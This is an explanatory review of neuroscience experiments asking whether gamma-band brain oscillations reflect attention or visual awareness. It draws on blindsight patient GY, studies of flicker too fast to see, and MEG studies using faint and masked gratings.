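# Gamma oscillations as a sign of attention rather than visual awareness

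## What gamma oscillations are and how attention is separated from awareness

Gamma oscillations are fast rhythms in the activity of groups of neurons, at roughly 30 to 90 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). They occur across the cortex, in the hippocampus and in several deeper structures, during both waking and sleep. They are famous mostly because Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested, in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), that a person consciously sees an object when the neurons that respond to its features fire together in a rhythm of about 40 to 70 Hz. Experimenters have since found that gamma is stronger when people see a stimulus than when they miss it. It is also stronger when they attend to a stimulus than when they ignore it. People mostly see what they attend to, so we cannot tell from these results whether gamma goes with seeing or with attending. Answering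 that question takes experiments that vary attention and awareness separately, and these are easy to misread without some knowledge of what produces the rhythm and what the instruments pick up.

Researchers used the term "gamma" before they became interested in gamma's possible link to consciousness. According to *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (Buzsáki and Wang, 2012), Jasper and Andrews first wrote of gamma waves in 1938, referring to small waves at 35 to 45 Hz, and Walter Freeman's papers made "gamma oscillation" a common phrase in the 1980s. Researchers have never agreed on the limits of the band, so two studies of "gamma" may concern different signals. Buzsáki and Wang use 30 to 90 Hz, while Sedley and Cunningham (2013), in *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?*, found upper limits from 48 to 300 Hz in the literature.

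### How neurons produce the rhythm

Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they connect to. A minority are interneurons, most of which inhibit their neighbours. In the standard account of gamma, a group of pyramidal cells fires and excites interneurons, which fire a few milliseconds (ms) later. The interneurons release the transmitter GABA onto the pyramidal cells and onto one another, which briefly stops nearly all the cells in the group from firing. This inhibition wears off in all the cells at about the same time, so the pyramidal cells with enough excitation fire nearly together and the cycle starts again. At 40 Hz, one cycle takes 25 ms. Buzsáki and Wang put the lag between pyramidal and interneuron spikes at about 5 ms, up to a quarter of a cycle, and in this model the delays in the loop set the frequency.

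The interneurons most important for gamma rhythms are basket cells containing the protein parvalbumin. They can sustain very fast firing, and their endings surround the cell bodies of pyramidal cells, where inhibition controls firing most strongly. Experiments in mice provide causal evidence for their role. Pulses of light at 40 Hz produced a gamma rhythm in mice whose basket cells carried light-sensitive channels, but not in mice whose pyramidal cells carried them. The pyramidal cells responded rhythmically to light at 8 Hz instead.

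Interneurons can also generate gamma among themselves if they are driven strongly enough, as happens in tissue slices. The review *Common oscillatory mechanisms across multiple memory systems* describes this as an unlikely source of gamma in the intact brain, because interneurons there are always in a network with pyramidal cells. Buzsáki and Wang think the two mechanisms may work together.

Gamma oscillations are rhythms of neural populations, and a single pyramidal cell usually fires irregularly and skips many cycles. They come in short bursts of varying frequency, so comparing them to a 40-Hz clock is misleading. They also group spikes in time. Spikes that reach a neuron within one gamma cycle add up, so they have more effect than spikes spread over a longer period. The theory of communication through coherence builds on this effect and proposes that a receiving area responds best to inputs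 that arrive in the excitable part of its own gamma cycle.

### What the instruments detect

An electrode inside the brain picks up two kinds of signal. One is spikes, the output of nearby neurons. Experimenters can sometimes assign spikes to single cells, and otherwise count them together as multi-unit activity. The other is the local field potential, a slower voltage that arises mainly from currents at the synapses around the electrode. In the gamma range, the local field potential largely reflects basket cells inhibiting many pyramidal cells at once. These recordings come mostly from animals, and from patients with electrodes implanted to find the source of their epilepsy. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* points out that even an electrode inside the brain can pick up gamma from several small circuits.

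Most human data come from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce. Both methods sum activity over large patches of cortex and cannot detect the spikes of single cells. Sedley and Cunningham judge that EEG and MEG can detect the same gamma patterns as electrodes in the brain, but with a far lower signal-to-noise ratio, so researchers often have to reconstruct the sources inside the head before any gamma stands out. Several MEG studies found that human gamma depends on the stimulus in the same way as gamma recorded by electrodes in macaques.

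EEG can show an apparent burst of gamma over the visual cortex about 300 ms after a stimulus when the reference is an electrode on the nose or the average of all electrodes. Microsaccades, the tiny involuntary jumps of the eyes, can account for all of it. Sedley and Cunningham excluded EEG studies open to this problem from their review. This is especially troublesome for research on awareness because, if people move their eyes differently after a stimulus they have noticed, the artefact will look just like a gamma correlate of seeing.

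### Power, phase and coherence

After filtering, the gamma signal at one site on trial $k$ has an amplitude $A_k$ and a phase $\phi_k$, the point that the rhythm has reached in its cycle, from 0 to 360 degrees. Gamma power is the average of $A_k^2$ over trials. Gamma coherence concerns two sites, $x$ and $y$, and how constant the difference between their phases is. One common measure is

$$C = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{i(\phi_{x,k}-\phi_{y,k})}\right|$$

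$C$ is the length of the average of $N$ arrows, one per trial, each of length one and with its angle set by the phase difference on that trial. If the difference is the same every time, $C$ is 1, whether the two rhythms run in step or one always lags by 90 degrees (5 ms at 50 Hz). If the difference varies at random, the arrows cancel and $C$ is near 0.

Gamma power can rise in two areas without coherence between them. Buzsáki and Wang describe gamma bursts in two areas that grow and shrink together because a slower rhythm modulates both, although the gamma waves themselves have no fixed phase relation. More gamma at one or both sites is therefore weak evidence that the sites are exchanging signals through gamma. A rise in power can also increase the measured coherence without any change in coupling, because phase is easier to estimate in a strong signal.

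Phase also distinguishes evoked from induced gamma. Evoked gamma has the same phase after the stimulus on every trial, so it remains when the experimenter averages the raw traces. Induced gamma also follows the stimulus, but its phase varies from trial to trial, so it cancels out in that average and appears only if the experimenter computes power on each trial first.

Gamma activity can be narrowband or broadband. Narrowband gamma forms a distinct peak in the spectrum. Sedley and Cunningham put this peak at around 40 to 50 Hz in macaque visual cortex, with a width of 10 to 20 Hz; in humans it is nearer 60 Hz. It appears for large, high-contrast patterns such as gratings and lasts as long as they are shown. Broadband gamma has no clear peak and extends from about 30 Hz to 160 Hz or beyond. It is mostly a brief response to the onset of a stimulus. It rises and falls with multi-unit activity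 so closely that some researchers think it is the electrical trace of the spikes themselves, whereas the strength of narrowband gamma varies inversely with multi-unit activity. An increase in "gamma power" for seen stimuli may therefore reflect a stronger rhythm or only more firing, and Buzsáki and Wang ask for statistical proof of periodicity before it is called an oscillation.

Even if gamma is a genuine rhythm, its function is still uncertain. Sedley and Cunningham point out that whatever increases the input to a patch of cortex will tend to increase its gamma, whether gamma helps to pass the signal on or holds it back.

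### The 40-Hz hypothesis and its retreat

In 1990, Crick and Koch set out to solve the binding problem. Different visual areas process different features, such as motion in area MT and colour and shape in V4, yet a person sees one moving red ball. There are far too many possible objects for each to have its own neuron, so something must quickly and briefly join the scattered neurons that respond to one object. Crick and Koch adopted the suggestion, which they credit mainly to Christoph von der Malsburg, that these neurons fire in synchrony, and added that oscillations were the easiest way to synchronise them.

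In their scheme, attention bound an object's features together. They wrote that "awareness and attention are intimately bound together". A map of conspicuous locations in the visual field would select one place. Feedback, perhaps through the thalamus, would then start or synchronize 40-Hz oscillations in the neurons that responded to that place in each area. The bound features would enter working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, and the person would be aware of the object. They also thought that the brain might sustain only a few distinct oscillations at once, which would explain attention's small capacity.

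Crick and Koch's main evidence came from the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats. Two groups of neurons roughly 7 mm apart oscillated at about 50 Hz, and their activity was more closely correlated when one long bar moved across both receptive fields than when two separate short bars did. Most of these cats were under light anaesthesia, so it was unclear what, if anything, they saw, although similar oscillations were also found in alert cats. Crick and Koch admitted that they had no experimental support for the step from gamma to working memory.

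Under this hypothesis, gamma should accompany attention as much as awareness, because attention starts the oscillation. A finding that attention raises gamma is therefore consistent with it. Gamma rising with attention but without awareness would be a problem for the hypothesis. Crick and Koch very tentatively allowed for a rich "fleeting awareness" of the wider scene that did not depend on this kind of binding, or presumably on the oscillations.

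Crick and Koch (2003) no longer thought that synchronized firing, at 40 Hz or otherwise, was sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness, which they defined as the smallest set of neural events that produces one particular aspect of conscious perception. They now described perception as a contest between coalitions, groups of neurons that support one another's firing, in which the winning coalition determines what the person is conscious of. Synchrony might help a coalition while it was forming, but the brain might not need it for a single bar in an empty field, which has few rivals, and a coalition that had already won might persist without it. The change came with this new framework, not from one decisive experiment. In the framework, synchrony was neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, and gamma had nearly the same role as attention, which in the same paper biases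 the contest between coalitions.

### Why a comparison of seen with unseen is not enough

*On the Neural Mechanisms Subserving Consciousness and Attention* (Tallon-Baudry, 2012) gives the usual experimental definitions of attention and awareness. Experimenters manipulate attention by specifying in advance which aspect of the stimulus is relevant, such as its location or colour, and measure awareness by asking whether the subject saw it. To direct spatial attention, they commonly use a cue that points to one side of the screen. Task relevance is related to attention but different. A stimulus is task-relevant if it bears on what the subject has been asked to do. A shape in plain view may be irrelevant to the task, and a cue may direct attention to a place where nothing relevant then appears.

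The experimenter assigns attention but can only observe awareness through the participant's decision and response, which involve brain activity of their own.

In the most common experiment on awareness, researchers present the same faint or masked stimulus many times, then subtract brain activity on the unseen trials from activity on the seen trials. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues argued in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (2012) that the difference contains the neural correlate of awareness, the prerequisites that made awareness more likely on those trials, and the consequences of having been aware. They thought this mixture could explain why some studies found a difference between seen and unseen trials at about 100 ms after the stimulus or earlier, and others only after 300 ms.

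Some prerequisites for visual awareness occur before there is anything to see. When a magnetic pulse is applied to the head, the phase of the brain's 10-Hz alpha rhythm before the pulse affects whether the person sees a flash. The likelihood of a flash differs by 15% between opposite phases, and the effect extends back about 400 ms before the pulse. Because the phase precedes the flash, it cannot be the experience of it. Attention is also a prerequisite, because it can lift a weak signal over the threshold for awareness.

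The clearest example of a consequence of awareness comes from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Some of them fire when a patient reports recognizing a picture and stay silent when the patient does not, so their firing alone distinguishes the two kinds of trial. Yet people who have lost this region still see from moment to moment, but they don't remember what they saw. Aru and colleagues therefore favour the view that these neurons are not a correlate of awareness, even though they track it almost perfectly. Performance is another confound, because people do better with stimuli that they see. When Lau and Passingham equalized performance in a brain-imaging study, the difference between conscious and unconscious conditions shrank from a large frontal and parietal network to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

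Attention alone can make gamma power look like a correlate of awareness. Suppose a cue draws attention to the stimulus on 100 trials and away from it on another 100, and the subject sees the stimulus on 70 of the attended trials and 40 of the unattended ones. Suppose also that gamma power rises by 10% on every attended trial and does not rise on the others, whether or not the subject sees the stimulus. Attended trials make up 64% of the 110 seen trials and 33% of the 90 unseen ones, so gamma rises by an average of 6.4% for seen stimuli and 3.3% for unseen ones, although it is linked to awareness only through attention. Leaving out the cue does not solve the problem, because attention still drifts and the experimenter has no record of where it was.

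### Attended or not, seen or not

Researchers can separate attention from awareness by varying the two independently and comparing gamma across four conditions: attended and seen, attended and unseen, unattended and seen, and unattended and unseen.

| Gamma across the four conditions | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Stronger for attended stimuli, seen or unseen | This gamma goes with attention and is not sufficient for awareness |
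| Stronger for seen stimuli, attended or not | This gamma is a candidate correlate of awareness, if it is not some other prerequisite or a consequence |
| One band, area or time window goes with attention and another with awareness | There are at least two gamma signals, and a claim about "gamma" has to name one |
| Stronger only for stimuli both attended and seen | Attention may control access to awareness, or this gamma may reflect what people do with an attended percept |
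| Raised equally in all four | Gamma follows the stimulus |
| Absent for some seen stimuli | Gamma is not necessary for awareness |

If attention raises gamma for stimuli that subjects do not see, then gamma of that kind, strength and location is not sufficient for awareness of the stimulus. A defender of the link could reply that awareness needs stronger gamma, gamma in a different area, or coherence between areas rather than power within one. These replies are reasonable, but each replaces the general claim with a narrower one that needs its own evidence. Subjects who are reluctant to say they saw something will also report some faintly seen stimuli as unseen, so a good experiment checks the reports against performance.

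The claim that gamma is necessary for awareness is harder to refute, because refuting it means showing that gamma is absent when a stimulus is clearly seen. EEG may fail to detect gamma that is present, and some stimuli do not produce narrowband gamma. Finding no gamma with electrodes inside the responding area would be much stronger evidence.

"Unattended" here means less attended, since a cue to the left reduces attention to the right without eliminating it. If gamma rises for seen stimuli on both sides, it is independent of the attention that the cue shifted, but it might still depend on the attention that remains. This result also would not settle the separate dispute over whether attention is necessary for awareness.

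Tallon-Baudry uses the same design to choose between three views of how attention and awareness are related. If awareness depends on attention, every neural correlate of awareness should change when the experimenter shifts the subject's attention. If attention depends on awareness, the correlates of attention should differ according to whether the subject saw the stimulus. If the two are separate and combine only when the subject decides what to report, some correlates of each should be independent of the other. She thinks the last view fits the data best. It would also explain why attention and awareness look inseparable in behaviour, since both influence what the subject reports.

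Varying attention and awareness independently deals with only one of the confounds that Aru and colleagues describe. On every seen trial, attended or not, the subject still registers that something appeared, remembers this and gives a different answer than on unseen trials, and any of this might involve gamma. To remove these confounds, the experimenter has to show people things they see but have no reason to report, and then needs another way of knowing that they saw them.

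## A patient with blindsight: attention and gamma without reported awareness

Of the four conditions, "attended and unseen" is the hardest to produce in a laboratory, because people are more likely to see what they attend to, but some brain injuries produce it. People who lose the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side of the brain become blind in the opposite half of the visual field, which is called hemianopia. Pöppel, Held and Frost asked such patients to guess where a stimulus had appeared in the blind area and to point to it. The patients insisted that they saw nothing, yet they could locate the stimuli. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight.

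GY, one of the most studied patients with blindsight, lost V1 in the left hemisphere and is blind in the right half of his visual field. He had lived with the injury for 31 years when Zeki and ffytche examined him for *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998). His damage is mostly limited to the visual cortex, whereas many hemianopic patients have also lost parts of the temporal or parietal lobe. He is useful for separating attention from awareness because the same stimulus in his blind field sometimes gives him a feeling "that something happened" and sometimes does not.

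### The two experiments on GY

Schurger, Cowey and Tallon-Baudry (2006), in *Induced gamma-band oscillations correlate with awareness in hemianopic patient GY*, looked for gamma activity that accompanied this feeling. As Sanchez-Lopez, Savazzi and colleagues (2020) summarize the experiment in *Neural bases of unconscious orienting of attention in hemianopic patients*, GY judged the orientation of stimuli in his blind field while MEG recorded his brain activity. The stimuli were shown at a contrast where he was aware of about half of them. Gamma activity at 44 to 66 Hz over the left occipito-parietal region correlated with his awareness, but alpha activity at 8 to 12 Hz did not.

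This study compared seen with unseen trials without controlling GY's attention, so gamma that varied only with his attention could have produced the same correlation.

In *Distinct and independent correlates of attention and awareness in a hemianopic patient* (2008), Schurger, Cowey and colleagues therefore added a cue at the centre of the screen. Such a cue usually points to where the target will appear (a valid trial) but sometimes points elsewhere (an invalid trial), and people who shift their attention to the cued location respond faster on valid trials. After the cue, GY judged the orientation of a target away from the centre of his gaze and reported whether he had been aware of it. The experimenters set the target's contrast at his threshold for reporting awareness.

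GY judged the orientation correctly more often than chance, and about equally often with and without awareness. A difference in accuracy therefore could not explain a difference in gamma between aware and unaware trials. His correct answers were also faster after valid cues than after invalid ones, even on trials where he reported no awareness. The cue had directed his attention, which affected how he processed targets he did not report noticing.

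The researchers then measured power from 30 to 90 Hz, averaged over the sensors above his left parieto-occipital cortex. Gamma power after the target depended on whether the cue had been valid and, independently, on whether GY reported awareness. In this one patient, some gamma activity was related to attention and some to awareness.

Schurger and colleagues interpret the attention effect as an involuntary re-orienting response, the shift of attention that occurs when a target appears somewhere other than expected. On this interpretation, the effect reflects attention moving, so we can learn little from it about gamma while attention stays on one location. Schurger and colleagues conclude that the brain activity behind this involuntary shift is similar with and without awareness.

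### Why the dissociation runs one way

Attention operated in GY without awareness, but the data did not support a two-way dissociation, because his awareness was not independent of his attention. His gamma response to the central cue, before any target appeared, was related to whether he later reported awareness of the target. Schurger and colleagues took this response as a measure of his attentional state.

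This is compatible with the finding that the awareness effect did not depend on the cue's validity, meaning whether the target appeared where GY expected it. The gamma response to the cue measures how he was attending before the target appeared, which can vary whether or not the cue is valid. A patient who is inattentive at the start of a trial may miss the target in either location. In Aru and colleagues' terms, gamma after the cue behaves like a prerequisite of awareness, while gamma after the target could be a correlate or a consequence of it.

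### What an effect near 40 Hz rules out

Cue validity changed gamma power at around 40 Hz whether or not GY reported awareness. Schurger and colleagues concluded that a stimulus can change power in the classic gamma band without producing awareness. This counts against the simplest version of the 40-Hz hypothesis, in which a 40-Hz response is enough for awareness.

Gamma could still be necessary for awareness, since the experiment did not show that GY was ever aware of a target without it. Some particular kind of gamma could also be sufficient, and the awareness effect in the same recordings and the 2006 result give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Because the signal was averaged across a group of MEG sensors, the attention and awareness effects may have come from neighbouring populations of neurons, only one of which is related to awareness.

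The claim that the effect of attention is independent of awareness is also somewhat uncertain, because an experiment can miss a small difference between the effect with awareness and the effect without it. The insufficiency argument requires only a real effect on trials without awareness, so the two effects do not have to be equal.

### What GY may have seen

The argument depends on GY having been unaware on the trials he reported as unaware. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested another patient, GR, and concluded that her apparent blindsight was severely degraded conscious vision. GY's reports are open to a similar doubt. According to *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, he tended to answer "no" when asked whether a stimulus was present, and this bias disappeared when the experimenters asked him to guess whenever he was unsure. He may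 therefore have sometimes answered "no" when he had a faint impression that he did not trust.

Patients with blind fields often have some experience of what happens there. All eight patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported at least occasional conscious vision in the blind field, or a non-visual sensation linked to the stimulus. Four of them did so on more than a tenth of trials. Zeki and ffytche had already found that GY's ability to discriminate stimuli correlated with his awareness of them. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* describes an equally close link in patient ST, and suggests that biased questioning of patients can explain reports of accurate but unconscious discrimination.

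Other evidence also suggests that GY's vision was at least partly unconscious. *The nature of blindsight* reviews an experiment in which he had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" for an arrow pointing left. Without awareness, he could do the ordinary task but performed at chance on the reversed one, as if the information could guide a direct response but he could not use it deliberately. Patients with blindsight are also better at choosing between two alternatives than at saying whether a stimulus was there, even after a correction for the difference between the tasks. A general reluctance to say "yes" would not produce that pattern.

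Residual vision on the unaware trials could reconcile the 2008 result with the claim that gamma is sufficient for awareness only if that vision changed with the validity of the cue, so that the change in gamma still accompanied a change in experience. This is possible, because attention can make a faint stimulus clearer, and a yes-or-no report is too coarse to rule that out.

On the aware trials, the patient reported only a feeling that something had happened, which is much less than seeing a striped patch and may not be visual at all. The gamma that accompanied this feeling may reflect the feeling itself or the decision to report it, so it is weak evidence about what happens in the brain when a person with intact vision sees an object.

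### Beyond a single patient

GY's V1 had been missing for about four decades by the time of these experiments, long enough that his remaining visual areas could have reorganized. Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2008), in *Neural Dissociation between Visual Awareness and Spatial Attention*, avoided this problem by showing faint gratings to healthy people.

Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues tested six other hemianopic patients, three with left-sided damage and three with right-sided damage. A central arrow indicated whether a grating would appear in the upper or lower part of the blind field, and it was correct on 75% of trials. Unlike GY, these patients judged the orientation of the gratings at chance. They still responded faster in the blind field when the arrow was correct, by about 35 ms after left-sided damage and 80 ms after right-sided damage. Attention can therefore operate on unseen stimuli in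 patients other than GY.

The gamma results were less consistent. In the patients with right-sided damage, EEG power was greater after valid cues at 30 to 50 Hz and at 50 to 70 Hz, between roughly 220 and 360 ms after the target. The patients with left-sided damage, the same side as GY's, showed cueing effects only at lower frequencies. Nine healthy participants, who could see the targets, showed no gamma effect either. EEG may have missed the gamma in these groups. The positive result is also uncertain. The gratings flickered at 30 Hz, so part of the signal may have been the cortex following the flicker, and the effect came at about the time when microsaccades can imitate gamma in EEG. These data are stronger evidence for unconscious attention than for a gamma signature of it.

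### Flicker too fast to see

In the experiments on patients, the researchers directed attention and measured the effect on gamma. Bauer, Cheadle and colleagues (2009), in *Gamma flicker triggers attentional selection without awareness*, tested whether gamma could direct attention in people with normal vision. Neurons in the visual cortex respond in time with a flickering light, so they reasoned that a patch flickering at 50 Hz would evoke gamma activity at its location and so attract attention to it, even if nobody could see the flicker.

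Participants looked at three small striped patches arranged around a central cross. For one second, one patch flickered at 50 Hz while the others flickered at 100 Hz, which is too fast to evoke a rhythmic response. The spacing of the stripes in one patch then changed slightly, and participants pressed a button to indicate which one. They responded 23 ms faster when the 50 Hz patch changed, and 19 of the 20 participants showed this effect. When asked to find the 50 Hz patch, they were correct 34% of the time; chance was 33%.

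The effect depended on frequency and timing:

| Condition | Effect on detecting the change |
|---|---|
| 40 or 50 Hz | Faster at the flickering patch |
| 25, 30 or 35 Hz | No reliable effect |
| Irregular flicker | No reliable effect |
| 50 Hz for 100 or 200 ms | No effect |
| 50 Hz for 300 or 400 ms | Faster at the flickering patch |
| Target 50 ms after the flicker ended | Still faster |
| Target 250 ms after the flicker ended | Effect gone |
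| Target 500 ms after the flicker ended | Tendency to be slower |

In another version, Bauer and colleagues told six participants that the change would usually occur on the side opposite the flicker. When the flicker was visible, at 25 Hz, they used it to shift their attention to the other side. With 50-Hz flicker, they were still faster when the change occurred on the flickering side, although it occurred on the opposite side in 80% of trials. This suggests that the flicker attracted attention automatically and that participants did not know where it was.

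The main objection came from van Diepen, Born and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Flicker in the Gamma-Band Range Does Not Draw Attention*. In the original experiment, the 50-Hz flicker stopped when the target changed and the patch switched to 100 Hz, which produces an illusory flash. Given feedback on their answers, participants could locate the flickering patch on 54% of trials with the switch and 40% without it, both better than chance. Van Diepen and colleagues reproduced the original effect, at 21 ms, when the flicker stopped at the change. When it continued to the end of the trial, the effect was 2 ms and not significant. Participants who made errors also tended to choose the patch that had flashed, as if they had mistaken the flash for the change.

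At 70 Hz, where participants could not locate continuous flicker, van Diepen and colleagues still found an advantage of 11 ms. They suspected a small difference in reaction time unrelated to attention, because 70-Hz and 140-Hz flicker also gave different reaction times for a single patch at the centre of gaze. But responses to the 70-Hz patch were slower in that test, which is the opposite of the effect they were trying to explain. Members of the original team replied in *Subliminal gamma flicker draws attention even in the absence of transition-flash cues* (Cheadle, Parton and colleagues, 2011). They accepted that the flash was real but reported an advantage of about 15 ms after removing it.

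A projector that draws 480 images per second can show 60-Hz flicker as a smooth wave. With this equipment, visible flicker at 20 to 48 Hz helped people find a target about a third of a second faster on average. Invisible flicker at 60 Hz or above gave no significant advantage, even when it lasted a full second. Searches took more than a second, so this test could have missed an effect of 15 ms. An effect as large as Bauer and colleagues first reported now looks unlikely without the flash, but it is still unclear whether a smaller one exists.

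Even a real effect would be weak evidence that gamma oscillations cause attention to shift. Bauer and colleagues recorded no brain activity and acknowledged that the strength of the response to each flicker, rather than its frequency, might have mattered. In the MEG recordings in *No Evidence for Entrainment* (Duecker, Gutteling and colleagues, 2021), the visual cortex followed flicker at up to 80 Hz, but this response coexisted with the brain's own gamma oscillations without entraining them. Flicker can therefore evoke activity at a gamma frequency without producing the rhythm that accompanies attention.

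The flicker experiments also separate attention from awareness, but in a narrower sense than the experiments on GY. The participants saw all three patches clearly but, if the flicker was really invisible, could not see that one of them was flickering. A cortical response to invisible flicker shows that activity at a gamma frequency does not make a person aware of that frequency, but it does not show whether gamma contributes to seeing the patch.

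## Faint gratings: one gamma band for awareness, another for attention

Wyart and Tallon-Baudry varied attention and awareness in people with healthy vision. They used gratings (small striped patches) so faint that participants reported seeing them on only about half the trials.

On each trial, a cue at the centre of the screen showed participants where to attend. A grating then appeared there or elsewhere while MEG recorded their brain activity. The gratings were physically identical, so any difference in gamma between seen and unseen trials had to come from the participant.

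Participants saw attended gratings only slightly more often than unattended ones. Attended gratings therefore made up nearly the same share of seen and unseen trials, so gamma linked only to attention was unlikely to be mistaken for a correlate of awareness. The analysis also treated attention and awareness as separate factors, so Wyart and Tallon-Baudry could check whether an effect of awareness held for both attended and unattended gratings, and whether an effect of attention held for both seen and unseen ones.

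They looked for gamma between 30 and 150 Hz and found two effects. Mid-frequency gamma was stronger after gratings that participants reported seeing, whether or not they were attending to that location. High-frequency gamma was stronger after attended gratings, whether or not participants saw them. (In her review, Tallon-Baudry calls the mid-frequency activity "low-frequency" gamma.) *Early dissociation between neural signatures of endogenous spatial attention and perceptual awareness* (Wyart, Dehaene and Tallon-Baudry, 2012) reports that both effects were in induced gamma and began more than 200 ms after the grating appeared.

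The awareness-related gamma came from the posterior lateral occipital cortex, a visual region on the outer side of the back of the brain. The source of the attention-related gamma is less certain, because the 2008 analysis compared signals at the MEG sensors and did not trace them to particular areas.

This experiment does not support the claim that gamma follows attention alone. High-frequency gamma rose for stimuli that people did not report seeing, which agrees with the result from GY. But the mid-frequency effect looks like a correlate of awareness, because it was present for seen gratings away from the attended location and did not depend on the cue. Some of this effect could still reflect attention that the cue did not control.

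It is also unclear whether this gamma was a rhythm, because faint gratings are poor at inducing narrowband gamma and the high-frequency effect in particular may be broadband activity.

### One report from two signals

Participants saw attended gratings more often, even though the awareness-related gamma did not depend on attention. To find out why, Wyart and Tallon-Baudry related the strength of each gamma signal on a trial to what the participant reported on that trial. Mid-frequency gamma had most of the influence on the report, but high-frequency gamma had a small influence too.

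Tallon-Baudry interprets this as a decision that adds up two kinds of evidence. Let $C$ be the awareness-related activity on a trial and $A$ the attention-related activity. The participant answers "seen" when

$$w_C C + w_A A > \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold for saying "seen" and the weight $w_C$ is much larger than $w_A$. Suppose $C$ varies from trial to trial following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the threshold, and that attention has no effect on it. Without attention, the participant says "seen" on 50% of trials. If attention adds 0.1 to the total through $w_A A$, the figure rises to 54%. The reports change although the awareness-related activity has not changed at all.

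The same rule explains why the two analyses can give different impressions. Because $A$ contributes to the answer, it must be slightly stronger on average when people say "seen" than when they say "unseen" at the same level of attention. With a small weight, this difference is tiny, and a comparison of averages will tend to miss it. The averages showed an attention effect for both seen and unseen gratings, but only the single-trial analysis detected the contribution of $A$ to the report. The two signals are therefore only approximately independent in the data, as this model requires.

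This rule belongs to the last of Tallon-Baudry's three models of attention and awareness, the *cumulative influence* model, in which the two are separate until the decision about what to report. In her *gateway* model, awareness depends on attention. Influential theories of consciousness contain this idea, including the global workspace theory, in which a stimulus becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. In the *reverse dependence* model, attention depends on awareness. To illustrate how separate mechanisms can have a common result, she imagines a visitor puzzled by a contemporary painting. A strong lamp and an art critic's explanation can both help the visitor see it better, but by different means.

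The mid-frequency gamma did not depend on where attention was, which counts against the gateway model. The high-frequency gamma did not depend on whether people saw the grating, which counts against reverse dependence. Tallon-Baudry concludes that only the cumulative influence model is compatible with both findings.

The argument is good, but it depends on the absence of interactions, and MEG may miss weak ones. A defender of the gateway model could also say that a lone grating needs very little attention and that the uncued location still received enough. Tallon-Baudry acknowledges that nobody has established whether or how the brain implements the combined decision variable, and that other kinds of attention, such as attention to a colour or to a sudden event, may interact with awareness differently.

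### What a report of seeing measures

In *The Relationship between Visual Awareness, Attention, and Report*, a commentary published two months after the experiment, van Gaal and Fahrenfort (2008) welcomed the evidence that distinct neural processes underlie attention and awareness, but objected to how awareness was measured. A report results from a decision process, so it is unclear whether a "perceptual threshold" is the point at which the grating becomes visible or the point at which the participant is willing to say so.

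If a participant says "seen" only when the impression of stripes is strong, the gamma difference between seen and unseen trials reflects the strength of the evidence, or confidence in it. If the participant became more cautious halfway through, the same experience would count as seen before the change and unseen after it. The mid-frequency signal would still predict the answer, as Wyart and Tallon-Baudry found, but it would not be a correlate of awareness itself.

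Van Gaal and Fahrenfort also proposed testing whether activity at different frequencies is coupled, for example whether the strength of one rhythm varies with the phase of another. Two gamma signals can be coupled in this way even if their average power is independent, and the processes behind them would then be less separate than they look.

Later work gave some support to the worry about decisions. Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2009), in *How ongoing fluctuations in human visual cortex predict perceptual awareness*, found that gamma in the lateral occipital cortex before the stimulus appeared predicted whether participants would report seeing it. Tallon-Baudry interprets this as a decision bias, in which activity in the visual cortex can favour "present" before the stimulus appears. Greater excitability cannot be the whole explanation, because high activity before the stimulus did not necessarily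 lead to a larger response to it. The awareness-related gamma was found in the same region, so gamma there can affect reports without being a response to a stimulus.

In the gratings experiments, participants who were better at detecting the gratings were also better at judging their orientation, which suggests that their reports reflected what they had taken in and not only bias. But this correlation is between people, so it cannot show that each report accurately reflected experience. Comparisons of seen with unseen trials may also pick up what happens after perception, as Pitts and colleagues (2014) argued, and adjusting the threshold will not fix this.

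### The first 100 milliseconds

Attention usually strengthens the response of the visual cortex about 100 ms after a stimulus appears. This early boost might let weak stimuli into awareness, but the 2008 gratings were too faint to evoke a measurable early response, so they could not be used to test this. Wyart, Dehaene and Tallon-Baudry therefore used masking. They showed a stronger target for 17 ms, and 50 ms after its onset a high-contrast ring of stripes appeared around its location. Such a mask is thought to interrupt processing of the target, so people can miss targets strong enough to produce an early response.

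The researchers analysed data from 12 of the 16 participants, excluding four who kept moving their eyes towards the mask. A central arrow pointed to the location where 65% of the targets appeared. Participants first guessed the target's orientation and then chose between the words "present" and "absent", whose positions varied at random so that nobody could prepare a movement. They chose "present" on 51.0% of trials with a target and 10.9% of trials with only a mask.

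The main effects came in this order:

| Time after target | What differed | Dependence on the other factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90–110 ms, occipital | Stronger for cued targets | Equal for detected and missed targets |
| 110–130 ms, mainly temporal | Stronger for detected targets | Present at cued and uncued locations |
| From 220 ms, temporal and frontal | Stronger for detected targets | Present at cued and uncued locations |
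| 220–450 ms, parietal and temporal | Stronger for targets at the uncued location | Earlier and stronger if detected |

The early boost from attention did not predict whether a participant would detect the target. This is a problem for the version of the gateway model in which attention helps a stimulus to become conscious by making it effectively brighter. The timing of responses is also a problem for it. Neurons in V1 respond 30 to 40 ms earlier to high-contrast gratings, but attention generally strengthens early responses without speeding them up, as it did in the masking experiment by Wyart and colleagues. In that experiment, the temporal response peaked at about 145 ms for detected targets, 155 ms for missed ones and 164 ms when there was no target.

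The first awareness-related response differed between missed and absent targets, so it carried information about targets that people denied seeing and was not a pure reflection of their experience. The response after 220 ms was all-or-none, stronger for detected targets and the same for missed and absent ones. Wyart and colleagues suggest that the early response makes a later report more likely, and that the late one is closer to a perceptual decision. This interpretation does not help separate experience from report, because the response that best fits the reports is also the one most likely to reflect the decision.

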